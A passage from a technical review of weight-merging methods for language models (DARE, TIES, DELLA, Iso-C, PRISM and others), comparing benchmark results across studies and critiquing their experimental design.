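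Deng and colleagues found a similar failure in a maths model whose updates averaged 0.017. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to zero when DARE dropped 30% of the updates at random, but only to 61.0 when the smallest 30% were removed. When updates are large, dropping the smallest ones is therefore safer than dropping updates at random.

Their own method, DAREx, mainly changes the rescaling. At a drop rate of 99%, DARE multiplies the survivors by 100. DAREx multiplies them by a smaller factor, $1/q$, which the user tunes on validation data or by comparing the model's outputs before and after dropping. The algebra above explains why a smaller factor helps. The expected squared error in a single output is lowest at

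$$q=(1-p)+p\,r ,$$

so the best factor shrinks as the output comes to depend on fewer entries. With 99% of updates gone, three maths models of 7 billion weights all scored zero on GSM8K under DARE. With a tuned factor they scored roughly 20 to 36, against 55 to 66 when intact. Deng and colleagues also added a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps updates small. On a sentiment test, again at 99%, this raised a BERT model's accuracy after DARE from 51.0% to 88.2%.

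### Merging instruction, maths and code specialists

Yu and colleagues then merged WizardLM, WizardMath and a code model, three specialists built on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. MBPP in the table is a second programming test. Each arrow goes from the score without DARE to the score with it.

| | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 67.20 | 2.20 | 36.59 | 34.00 |
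| WizardMath | – | 64.22 | – | – |
| Code specialist | – | – | 23.78 | 27.60 |
| **Task arithmetic** | | | | |
| Instruction + maths | 67.04 → 67.45 | 66.34 → 66.26 | 28.66 → 26.83 | 30.60 → 32.40 |
| Instruction + code | 68.07 → 67.83 | – | 31.70 → 35.98 | 32.40 → 33.00 |
| Maths + code | – | 64.67 → 65.05 | 8.54 → 10.37 | 8.60 → 9.80 |
| All three | 69.03 → 69.28 | 58.45 → 56.48 | 18.29 → 23.17 | 29.80 → 31.60 |
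| **TIES** | | | | |
| Instruction + maths | 68.63 → 68.70 | 15.77 → 36.16 | 37.80 → 36.59 | 35.60 → 37.00 |
| Instruction + code | 63.63 → 67.15 | – | 0 → 18.29 | 0 → 26.40 |
| Maths + code | – | 63.23 → 64.82 | 9.76 → 10.37 | 22.40 → 23.60 |
| All three | 65.91 → 72.50 | 62.55 → 58.00 | 21.95 → 29.27 | 30.40 → 31.40 |

The paper highlights three merges, all using task arithmetic with DARE, that beat a specialist on its own task: by 3.10% on AlpacaEval, 3.18% on GSM8K and 19.57% on MBPP. Without DARE, the same merges beat the specialists by 2.72%, 3.30% and 17.39%, so nearly all of the improvement came from merging. The MBPP gain also reflects a weak code specialist, which was worse at programming than WizardLM. The merged model scored 33.00 on MBPP, still slightly below WizardLM.

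DARE's largest gain with task arithmetic was 4.88 points on HumanEval, in the three-way merge. That is eight more correct answers out of 164, and the same merge lost two points on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues also combined DARE with five merging methods on two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, where the average effect ranged from −0.03% to +0.84%. They tried nine drop rates and kept the best, and that selection alone could produce gains this small even if dropping did nothing.

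The DARE paper also reports a model merged with DARE that ranked first among 7-billion-weight models on a public leaderboard in January 2024. Its average score was 75.49, compared with 75.29 for the better of its two parents. The drop rate was only 50%, and the paper gives no score for the same merge without DARE.

### Does dropping reduce interference?

Dropping makes collisions rarer. If the maths specialist raised a weight by 0.06 and the code specialist lowered it by 0.02, a plain sum changes it by +0.04. At a drop rate of 90%, both entries are dropped 81% of the time. Each is kept alone 9% of the time, rescaled to +0.6 for maths or −0.2 for code, and both are kept 1% of the time, giving +0.4. But the average change is still +0.04. The cancellation now happens in the layer's output, where the effects of large increases to some weights offset those of large decreases to others.

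For a single linear layer and a plain sum, DARE adds noise without changing the expected interference. Each specialist's random draw also disturbs the outputs on the other specialists' tasks. Dropping could still help in practice because a full network is not linear, but the usual argument about collisions is no reason to expect it.

When the merge is a plain sum, dividing every remaining update by $1-p$ has the same effect as dividing the merge coefficient by $1-p$, so rescaling is not a separate factor. Showing that a gain comes from sparsity requires comparing merges with and without dropping, each at its own best coefficient and preferably over several random draws.

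Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, came close to this comparison. They merged the same three specialists and searched for good settings for each method. For plain sums of two specialists, random dropping made little difference:

| | No dropping | Random dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction + maths | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Instruction + code | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Maths + code | 29.6 | 27.9 |

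With all three specialists, random dropping led 49.4 to 40.1. Most of that lead came from MBPP, where the merge without dropping scored zero. Yu and colleagues got 29.80 there when they summed the same specialists without dropping, so the zero probably has more to do with the settings than with sparsity.

Results on image models are less favourable to random dropping. In *Model Breadcrumbs*, Davari and Belilovsky (2023) merged eight CLIP specialists and measured the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of each specialist's. Task arithmetic scored 77.66%, but dropping updates at random lowered the score to 74.00%.

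Other work adjusts the scale or proportions of a merge rather than its sparsity. *MAGIC* (2025) corrects the magnitude of a merged model's weights or internal features after the merge, without training, and improved existing methods by 8% on Llama 2. *Mixup Model Merge* (Zhou, 2025) improved merges of two language models by choosing each one's share at random.

### DARE combined with TIES

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) defines DARE-TIES as TIES with random dropping in place of trimming, leaving the sign election and the disjoint mean unchanged. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, DARE improved TIES far more than it improved task arithmetic. They attributed the difference to trimming, which removes small but useful updates. After DARE, most entries are already zero, so trimming does little further damage.

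Dropping also disables most of the sign election, so heavy dropping turns TIES back into a noisy form of task arithmetic. At a drop rate of 90%, two specialists' entries rarely survive at the same weight, so their signs seldom conflict. For the weight with changes of +0.06 and −0.02, TIES without trimming gives +0.06, while DARE-TIES gives +0.042 on average, almost the same as the plain sum of +0.04.

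The scores for pairs fit this account. Where TIES did very badly, on maths in one pair and on code in another, DARE moved the scores part of the way towards those of task arithmetic. Deep and colleagues' results for the instruction and code pair also fit. Without dropping, the plain sum scored 33.2 on MBPP, and adding a sign election cut the score to zero. Random dropping before the election brought it back to 32.8. The three-way merge by Yu and colleagues is harder to explain, because DARE-TIES scored 72.50 on AlpacaEval, above both ordinary TIES and task arithmetic.

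This matters for Deep and colleagues' main result, an average lead of 11.1 points over merging without dropping, because their baseline included the sign election. Much of the lead therefore comes from repairing damage that a plain sum of the instruction and code updates would have avoided.

### Choosing entries by size

DELLA, a method from Deep and colleagues, also drops entries at random, but is more likely to keep large ones. It ranks the entries in each row of a weight matrix by size and gives larger ones a lower drop rate. With an average drop rate of 70% and a spread of 20 percentage points, the largest entry has a drop rate of about 60% and the smallest about 80%. DELLA then divides each remaining entry by its probability of being kept, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Large entries cause most of the noise from random dropping, so keeping them more often reduces it.

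In the three-way merge with a sign election, DELLA averaged 57.9, TIES 57.2 and DARE 56.5. DELLA's lead is small for a method with an extra setting to tune. In a test on WizardMath alone, assigning the same range of drop rates at random instead of by size lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, which is better evidence that an update's size matters.

Merged models tolerated less dropping than single specialists. The 13-billion-parameter WizardMath scored 61.8 after DARE dropped 90% of its updates, close to its score of 63.5 with none dropped. But when Deep and colleagues raised DELLA's drop rate from 50% to 90% in the three-way merge, the merge's average score fell from 57.5 to 42.1. Noise from the three models' separate random draws may explain part of this decline.

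Davari and Belilovsky's Model Breadcrumbs drops entries by size, not at random. In each layer, it removes the smallest entries and the very largest, then adds up the rest with a tuned merge coefficient. On the eight CLIP specialists, removing the smallest 90% and the largest 1% scored 83.35, against 77.66 for task arithmetic with its best coefficient. Since both coefficients were tuned, that tuning alone can't explain the lead, but Breadcrumbs also has two more settings to tune. Removing both the smallest and the largest entries worked better than removing either group alone.

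The benefit of discarding the largest entries is hard to reconcile with TIES and DELLA, which treat those entries as the most valuable. However, an entry can be valuable to its own specialist and still disrupt the others. Davari and Belilovsky found that their method brought the task vectors for similar tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs, closer to perpendicular, and suggested that this was why the merges improved.

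DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs are standard options in Arcee AI's *mergekit*, each with or without a sign election. A later comparison, *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), tested eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and tuned DARE's settings on validation data. DARE tended to rank below TIES and task arithmetic, particularly on the larger models, and He and colleagues suspected that its randomness was the cause. Yu and colleagues had found that larger models tolerate more dropping, but that tolerance did not produce better merges in these tests.

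## Merging up to twelve public checkpoints

The original tests of TIES and DARE used specialists with clearly separate tasks. On public model-sharing sites, many fine-tunes overlap in purpose, and many do worse on general tests than the model they started from. In *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) at a time. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model. TIES with twelve models finished 4.32 points below the base on average, and the researchers concluded that current merging methods do not carry over directly to modern language models. In the 2026 journal version, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, TIES finishes 0.13 points above the base. This version concludes more mildly that, on a random mix of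 public models, methods other than task arithmetic typically bring no notable improvement.

### Twelve fine-tunes of four models

Hitit and colleagues used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. For each model, they picked a pool of twelve fine-tunes from Hugging Face. Together, the four pools include a theorem prover, several finance models, an Italian-language model and an evaluator of offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. Every pool also has at least one "abliterated" model, whose makers removed its tendency to refuse requests. The smaller Llama's pool also has a safety specialist from MergeBench that was trained to refuse requests, so some merges combined it with an abliterated model.

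For each base model they drew fifteen random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, added the full set of twelve, and tested every method on the same subsets. They scored each merge by its average accuracy on sixteen benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of common sense, science, medicine and general knowledge. None of the benchmarks measures refusals, so the effect of the abliterated models on safety is unknown.

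### Model Stock and the subspace methods

Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested Model Stock and three methods that work on the structure of each weight matrix.

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, designed their method for fine-tunes of a single task. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and found that accuracy rose with the number of models averaged, from 79.72% for one to 80.24% for two and 80.59% for all fifty. Model Stock estimates the centre of such a group from only a few members, by moving their average back towards the base model:

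$$\theta_{\text{Stock}} = \theta_0 + t\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i, \qquad t = \frac{n\cos\varphi}{1+(n-1)\cos\varphi}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the typical angle between two task vectors, measured separately in each layer. The formula treats what the task vectors share as signal and the rest as noise, which is sensible for repeated runs of one task. But when the models specialize in different tasks, the part they don't share contains their skills. If twelve task vectors have a cosine of 0.5, $t$ is 0.92 and the result is close to their average. At 0.005, nearer to what Hitit and colleagues measured, $t$ is only 0.06 and the result is almost the base model. They acknowledge that they used Model Stock outside its intended setting and call this a stress test.

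The other three methods use the singular value decomposition. Within one layer, a task vector is a matrix $\Delta$, and the decomposition splits it into simple terms:

$$\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each term responds to one direction $v_j$ in the layer's input and pushes the output in one direction $u_j$, with a strength $\sigma_j$ called the singular value. A few strong terms often dominate. Two task vectors can be almost perpendicular as a whole and still overlap in their strongest terms. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* cites this finding as a reason to distrust the overall cosine.

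Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, found evidence for this on image models. The cosine similarity between a specialist's task vector and the merged one poorly predicted how much of the specialist's gain survived. The share of the specialist's matrix that lay within the merged matrix's main output directions predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.88. Tasks that resembled others in the merge, such as the digit-reading tasks, did well on both measures.

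TSV-Merge removes overlap between specialists. It takes the strongest $1/n$ of the terms from each of the $n$ specialists, places all their output directions side by side in a matrix $U$, and does the same with the input directions in $V$. It then replaces $U$ and $V$ with the nearest matrices whose columns are all perpendicular, $U_\perp$ and $V_\perp$, and rebuilds the update with the original strengths $\Sigma$:

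$$\Delta_{\text{TSV}} = U_\perp\,\Sigma\,V_\perp^{\top}.$$

*Model Merging* (2026) reports that this reduced the measured overlap on an image model and significantly raised its accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks.

Iso-C, from Marczak and colleagues, starts from the sum of the task matrices and replaces every singular value with their mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$\Delta_{\text{Iso-C}} = \bar\sigma\sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

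In a plain sum, directions that several tasks share become strong, and a task with unusual directions gets little weight. Iso-C evens this out by replacing each singular value with the average of them all, so values of 8, 2, 1 and 1 would all become 3.

Subspace Boosting also strengthens the weak directions, but leaves the strong ones unchanged. It works on an update that another method has merged. It adds up the singular values, starting from the largest, until the total reaches a set share of their sum, then raises all the remaining values to the last one added. Hitit and colleagues set the share at 20%. In the same example, the first value is two thirds of the sum, so all four become 8. Real layers have far more singular values and the cutoff usually comes further down the list, but boosting can never shorten the update.

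### Results

The table gives each method's average distance from the base model's score in percentage points, using the journal version's numbers.

| | Merge coefficient | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 1 | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | 0.1 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 1 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 1 | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
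| Iso-C | 1 | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | 1 | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES + Subspace Boosting | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |

Each base has only one twelve-model merge, so each figure in the last column is an average of four merges. All four task-arithmetic merges beat their base, by between 0.74 and 1.56 points. The Iso-C merge on the larger Llama was destructive, scoring 8.84 points below its base.

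Task arithmetic needs several models to be reliable. With two models, it beat the base in 49% of merges, compared with 78% for TIES. With six or more, task arithmetic always beat the base, but these merges are not fully independent because they draw on the same twelve models. For example, any two subsets of ten share at least eight models.

### How far the merges moved from the base

Hitit and colleagues attribute the losses to the straight-line distance between each merged model's weights and the base model's. This distance was generally below 50 for task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, with or without Subspace Boosting. For TSV-Merge and Iso-C, it was often between 100 and 300 on the two smaller models and above 300 on the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights out of the low-loss region around the base model, so the merged models lost abilities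 the base model already had.

The change in the TIES results supports this. The journal version used a smaller merge coefficient than the preprint, apparently 0.1 instead of 1, and still kept the largest 10% of entries. With twelve models, the average rose from −4.32 to +0.13 for TIES and from −8.67 to +0.36 for TIES with Subspace Boosting. A smaller coefficient shortens the update without changing its direction, so the update's length must have caused most of the damage.

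This result is weak evidence for TIES, though. The lowest coefficient they tried, 0.1, gave the best accuracy. A coefficient of zero would return the base model, so a score close to the base model's at 0.1 mostly reflects how little the merge has changed. They also chose the coefficient using the same benchmarks they report results on.

Distance from the base can't fully explain the losses, because task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting stayed fairly close to the base and still lost 4.52 points with two models, while TSV-Merge moved much further and lost 1.41. On the larger Qwen3, boosting a two-model merge lowered the score by 7.95 points. Chen and colleagues moved a model's weights in random and in deliberately damaging directions and found that direction matters as well as distance. The weak directions that boosting amplifies may be mostly noise when the merge contains only two unrelated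 fine-tunes.

### A sum or an average

The fairness of the comparison depends on how Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic, the winning method. Their formula adds up the task vectors with a coefficient of 1, but they explain in their appendix that they left on mergekit's normalisation option, which divides the sum by the number of models. With a coefficient of 1, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models, which is the simplest way to merge them.

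The division makes a large difference to the size of the update. If $n$ task vectors are perpendicular and all have length $\ell$, their sum and their average have lengths

$$\Big\|\sum_i\tau_i\Big\| = \sqrt{n}\,\ell, \qquad \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\tau_i\Big\| = \frac{\ell}{\sqrt n}.$$

If twelve task vectors are orthogonal and each has length $\ell$, their sum has length $3.46\,\ell$ and their average has length $0.29\,\ell$. The public fine-tunes' task vectors are close to orthogonal. The cosines between them were all about 0.1 or less, except for three pairs in the larger Llama's pool, with cosines from 0.25 to 0.52.

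Hitit and colleagues turned normalisation off to test the effect of the division. Accuracy then fell rapidly as they raised the coefficient, even within the usual range. With normalisation on, accuracy stayed nearly flat for coefficients between 0.1 and 1.9 and dropped only at 10. For twelve models, an average with a coefficient of 10 is the same as a sum with a coefficient of 0.83, so the two experiments agree.

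They attribute the stability of the average to cancellation between unrelated updates. They also report that many pairs of task vectors agree in some layers and oppose each other in others, but they give only the signs of the layer-by-layer cosines, not their sizes. Perpendicular vectors do not cancel, and averaging twelve of them keeps every update at a twelfth of its strength, so the average is stable mainly because each update is diluted.

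Iso-C seems to have gone without this division. Replacing singular values with their mean cannot lengthen an update, because

$$\|\Delta_{\text{Iso-C}}\|^2 = r\bar\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{r}\Big(\sum_j\sigma_j\Big)^2 \le \sum_j\sigma_j^2 .$$

Iso-C ended much further from the base than task arithmetic did, which suggests that it started from the plain sum of the updates. For twelve models, the sum is twelve times as long as the average, and if Iso-C had started from the average, it would have ended no further from the base than task arithmetic. TSV-Merge doesn't divide by the number of models either, and it keeps each specialist's strongest terms at full strength, so its update is roughly as large as a sum.

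So the comparison did not hold update size equal across methods. Marczak and colleagues meant users to choose Iso-C's coefficient on validation data, but Hitit and colleagues fixed it at 1 and published no test of other values for Iso-C or TSV-Merge. Given how much a smaller coefficient helped TIES, it could plausibly remove most of the losses of Iso-C and TSV-Merge as well. The ranking in the table can't show whether either would then beat the plain average, which remains an open question.

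### What a gain of one point means

This study uses the base model's score on general tests as its baseline. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base on these tests, and the average fine-tune scored 1.11 points below it, so a merge that mostly undoes the fine-tuning would look good by comparison. The retention formula isn't useful here because the gain from fine-tuning is negative for most of these models.

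The gain of 1.02 points is therefore not evidence that the merged models kept any specialist skills. The evaluation did not test whether a merge that included the theorem prover could still prove theorems, or whether one that included the Italian model still wrote good Italian. Much of those skills may well have been lost, because each task vector was scaled to a twelfth of its strength.

Most of the fine-tunes being merged were individually worse than the base model, so the gain from merging still needs explaining. Hitit and colleagues take it as a sign that the fine-tunes hold complementary knowledge. Another possibility is that the fine-tunes share a small improvement, and that averaging preserves it while shrinking their separate side effects, as in a model soup. A third is that moving the base model a small way towards almost any of the fine-tunes helps, while moving it all the way goes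 too far. Testing single fine-tunes with their weight changes scaled down would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include such a test.

Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. Their table undermines this comparison, because it lists 44% of the individual fine-tunes as better than the "best" one, and 75% for the smaller Qwen3. Whatever model they used as the reference, it was not the best in any of the four pools. Only the result for the larger Llama is clear. Its twelve-model merge scored 0.58 points below the reference, so it fell short of the true best fine-tune by at least that much.

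In a separate experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged models with distinct roles. For each of two Qwen3 models, they took three maths and three medical fine-tunes and compared merging the three from one domain with merging all six. On the larger model, adding the other domain made almost no difference to scores under any method. On the smaller one, it made more difference under Iso-C and boosted task arithmetic. They conclude that the losses in the main experiment came from the random mixture of models. But two merges that both stay close to the base model would also score alike, so similar scores don't establish that either merge kept its specialists' skills. The experiment also stopped at six models, and losses in the main experiment were smaller at six than at twelve.

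### Specialists with up to 64 billion weights

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) measured those skills directly in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* Yadav was also the first author of the TIES paper. They used Google's PaLM-2 in four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion weights, and trained one specialist for each of eight kinds of task, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and several forms of question answering. They trained one set of specialists from the pretrained models and another from versions that had already learned to follow instructions from data that excluded the experiment's tasks.

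They then merged two, four, six or eight specialists by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES, with three random selections of tasks for each combination, for a total of 384 merges. They divided the merged model's score by the specialist's score on the tasks in the merge, and by the base model's score on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on. The table shows the results for task arithmetic, with arrows going from two specialists to eight. The last column is for one model trained jointly on all eight kinds of task, starting from the instruction-tuned base.

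| Weights | Trained tasks, pretrained base | Trained tasks, instruction-tuned base | Unseen tasks, instruction-tuned base | Unseen tasks, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 1.03 → 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 → 0.42 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 1.06 → 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24 billion | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 1.05 → 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 → 0.67 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.09 | 1.05 |

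Larger models lost less, and the quality of the base model mattered even more than size. With eight specialists, a merge built on the smallest instruction-tuned model kept 86% of the specialists' scores, while one built on the largest pretrained model kept 67%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that instruction training separates the weights used for different skills. Some of the difference may come from how retention is measured, because an instruction-tuned model probably scores higher on these tasks before any specialist training. The paper doesn't report those starting scores, so readers can't calculate how much of the specialists' gains survived.

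On unseen tasks, the largest instruction-tuned merge scored higher than joint training, 1.09 to 1.05. The two tied at 24 billion weights, and joint training scored higher in smaller models. Joint training also scored higher on the largest pretrained model, 1.72 to 1.35.

Yadav and colleagues also found that the merging methods perform much the same in large instruction-tuned models. With eight specialists and 64 billion weights, all four methods scored 0.93 on the trained tasks. They suggest that a model this large has far more weights than the specialists' limited data require, so handling conflicts carefully matters less. The gap between the best and worst methods was 3 points at both 1 and 8 billion weights, then widened to 15 points at 24 billion, where averaging scored 0.77 and task arithmetic 0.92. It disappeared only at 64 billion weights, and only in the instruction-tuned model. In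 the pretrained model of that size, TIES scored 0.56 and the other three methods 0.67.

Both studies support using simple methods. Task arithmetic matched or beat TIES and DARE-TIES on the trained tasks in all 32 combinations of base, size and number of specialists that Yadav and colleagues tried. They did not test Model Stock or any subspace method, so their finding that methods converge does not conflict with the poor results of TSV-Merge and Iso-C. These poor results also came from models with at most 8 billion weights and from updates of very different sizes.

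Hitit and colleagues found that task arithmetic improved with every step from two models to twelve, while Yadav and colleagues found that it kept less of each specialist's skill with eight models than with two. Although these findings seem to conflict, Yadav and colleagues' figures show that both effects can occur in the same merge. In their largest instruction-tuned model, going from two specialists to eight raised the score on unseen tasks from 1.00 to 1.09 and lowered the score on trained tasks from 1.00 to 0.93. General benchmarks like those Hitit and colleagues used can reflect the gain on unseen tasks without revealing the loss on trained ones.

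## A maths and a code specialist: when averaging destroys the model

A merge can also destroy abilities that all of its parent models have. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a maths specialist with a code specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. The base model and both specialists each solve more than 80% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but the merged model solved 23%. Lee and colleagues propose a score, computed from the weights alone, to predict such merges, and a merging method, PRISM, to prevent them. The score identified five of their seven destructive merges, but the size of the merged update alone separates all seven from the harmless ones. PRISM keeps the merged model working mostly by leaving the base model almost unchanged.

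### The Math and Coder merge

The specialists, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, come from continued pretraining, which trains the base model further on large amounts of text from one domain. Lee and colleagues shrank the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one, averaged the two, and multiplied the average by a merge coefficient of 0.5. Because the coefficient here multiplies the average and not the sum, the merged model contains at most a quarter of each specialist's change. They merged only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, at their base values.

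The six-task average in the table covers GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. The other columns come from separate runs in which the models wrote out their answers. MATH is a set of 500 problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

| | Six-task average | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 38.2 |
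| Maths specialist | 61.5 | 34.1 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 53.6 |
| Code specialist | 64.8 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 41.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.5 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 5.8 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 17.7 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 24.6 |
| DELLA | 60.3 | 17.7 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 22.0 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 |

Both specialists score below the base on the six tasks, so some general ability had gone before the merge. Even so, task arithmetic finished 12 points below the weaker specialist. The damage grows quickly with the merge coefficient, as the six-task averages show:

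| Merge coefficient | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.4 | 49.5 | 35.1 | 28.8 |
| TIES | 66.1 | 61.1 | 49.3 | 30.4 |
| DELLA | 65.8 | 60.3 | 48.3 | 30.9 |
| PRISM | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 64.8 |

At a coefficient of 1, which applies the average in full, task arithmetic solves no GSM8K problems and does little better than guessing on the other benchmarks. TIES and DELLA degrade at slightly higher coefficients, but at 1 they perform about as badly.

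Other methods also recovered only when their updates became small. Iso-C scored 29.3 at a coefficient of 0.5 and 66.6 at 0.1, which supports the suspicion that overlong updates caused its losses in Hitit and colleagues' comparison. AdaMerging, which tunes a coefficient for each layer on unlabelled text, scored 51.6 at 0.5 and 67.9 at 0.1. A greedy soup, which adds a specialist only if it improves the model's predictions on sample text, rejected both specialists and returned the base model. DARE scored 30.0 with 90% of the updates dropped. Its update was 2.85 times as long as the plain average. The variance formula for random dropping gives exactly this ratio for two equally long task vectors with a cosine of 0.26, the value Lee and colleagues measured.

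*FroM* (2025) also reports failed merges with Qwen's maths model. Using TIES or DARE to merge the instruction-tuned Math and Coder models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave models that scored close to zero and produced only garbled text. According to the paper, the merges failed because extensive fine-tuning had broken the low-loss path between the models.

### Variance as a measure of interference

Lee and colleagues measure interference by task-vector variance. Take a single weight, let $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ be the changes that $n$ specialists made to it (after any rescaling), and let $m$ be their mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

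$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tau_i-m)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^2-2m\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i+m^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^2-m^2 .$$

The mean square, on the left of the final expression, measures how much the specialists changed the weight. Only the squared mean, $m^2$, is left after averaging, so the difference between the two is the amount that averaging removes.

The variance of two specialists' changes to a weight does not show whether averaging cancels the changes or halves one of them. Suppose one specialist moves a weight by 0.3 and the other by −0.3. The mean square is 0.09 and the mean is zero, so the variance is 0.09. If the changes to another weight are 0.6 and 0, the mean square is 0.18 and the mean is 0.3, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.3², which is again 0.09. Averaging cancels the first pair of changes because they are equal and opposite. In the second pair, it halves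 a change that only one specialist made, and that change may hold a skill the other lacks.

They therefore also compute how much of the variance comes from cancellation. For two specialists, the cancellation at a weight is the square of the change that is smaller in magnitude if the signs differ, and zero if they agree. Cancellation accounts for all of the variance when the changes are (0.3, −0.3) and none of it when they are (0.6, 0). The cancellation share, $\rho$, is the total cancellation over all merged weights divided by the total variance.

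### A score computed before merging

To turn variance into a forecast, Lee and colleagues assume that each specialist's change to a weight is a signal common to all the specialists plus random noise. The noise has a mean of zero, the same variance $v$ throughout a layer, and no dependence between specialists. Averaging $n$ independent noises leaves a variance of $v/n$, and multiplying by a merge coefficient $c$ turns the standard deviation into $c\sqrt{v/n}$. Since nobody can observe $v$, they substitute the measured variance, averaged over all the merged weights:

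$$\text{score}=c\sqrt{\frac{\bar V}{n}} .$$

Computing the variance for a 7-billion-weight model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor, but the score rests on strong assumptions. It treats everything the specialists do not share as noise, including the skills that make them specialists, and everything they do share as harmless, however large it is. The substitution is also rough for small merges, because with two specialists the measured variance averages only half of $v$.

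The Math and Coder merge has a score of 4.25 × 10⁻³, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.012 per weight. This is close to the update size at which Yu and colleagues found that DARE fails.

Lee and colleagues then evaluated 22 merges of two to eight specialists from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They called a merge destructive if its six-task average fell more than 10 points below the base model's or its perplexity rose above 100. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and the base model's was 8.6. They called a merge harmless if its average was no more than a point below the base model's. Seven merges were destructive and the other 15 were harmless. The table lists all seven destructive merges and four of the harmless ones.

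| Merge | Score (× 10⁻³) | Cancellation share | Base | Task arithmetic | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Destructive** | | | | | |
| 1.5B Japanese + biomedical | 5.19 | 0.342 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| 1.5B Math + Coder | 4.94 | 0.246 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| 7B Math + Coder | 4.25 | 0.293 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| 7B R1-Distill + Coder | 4.24 | 0.291 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B Math-PRM + Coder | 4.17 | 0.285 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
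| 7B Math + Finance | 0.653 | 0.036 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 7B Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.013 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| **Harmless** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek maths + chat | 0.228 | 0.348 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama R1-Distill + Tulu-3 | 0.089 | 0.346 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| 7B Math + Coder + Instruct | 0.042 | 0.443 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| 7B, eight similar fine-tunes | 0.003 | 0.720 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

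A threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ flags five of the seven destructive merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. Lee and colleagues set it after measuring nine merges, only two of which were destructive, both Math and Coder pairs. They then used it, unchanged, to predict the outcomes of fourteen more merges before evaluating them. Twelve predictions were correct, compared with the nine they would have got right by predicting "harmless" every time. All three merges they predicted would be destructive were destructive, but so were two of the eleven they predicted would be harmless.

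The score also flagged few distinct kinds of destructive merge. Every flagged public pair includes a Coder model, and the three at 7 billion weights have nearly identical scores, so they may be one case. Lee and colleagues trained the remaining flagged pair themselves. They also scored 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and none reached half the threshold. Those pairs could still be destructive, since the Math and Finance merge also scored well under half the threshold and lost 31 points.

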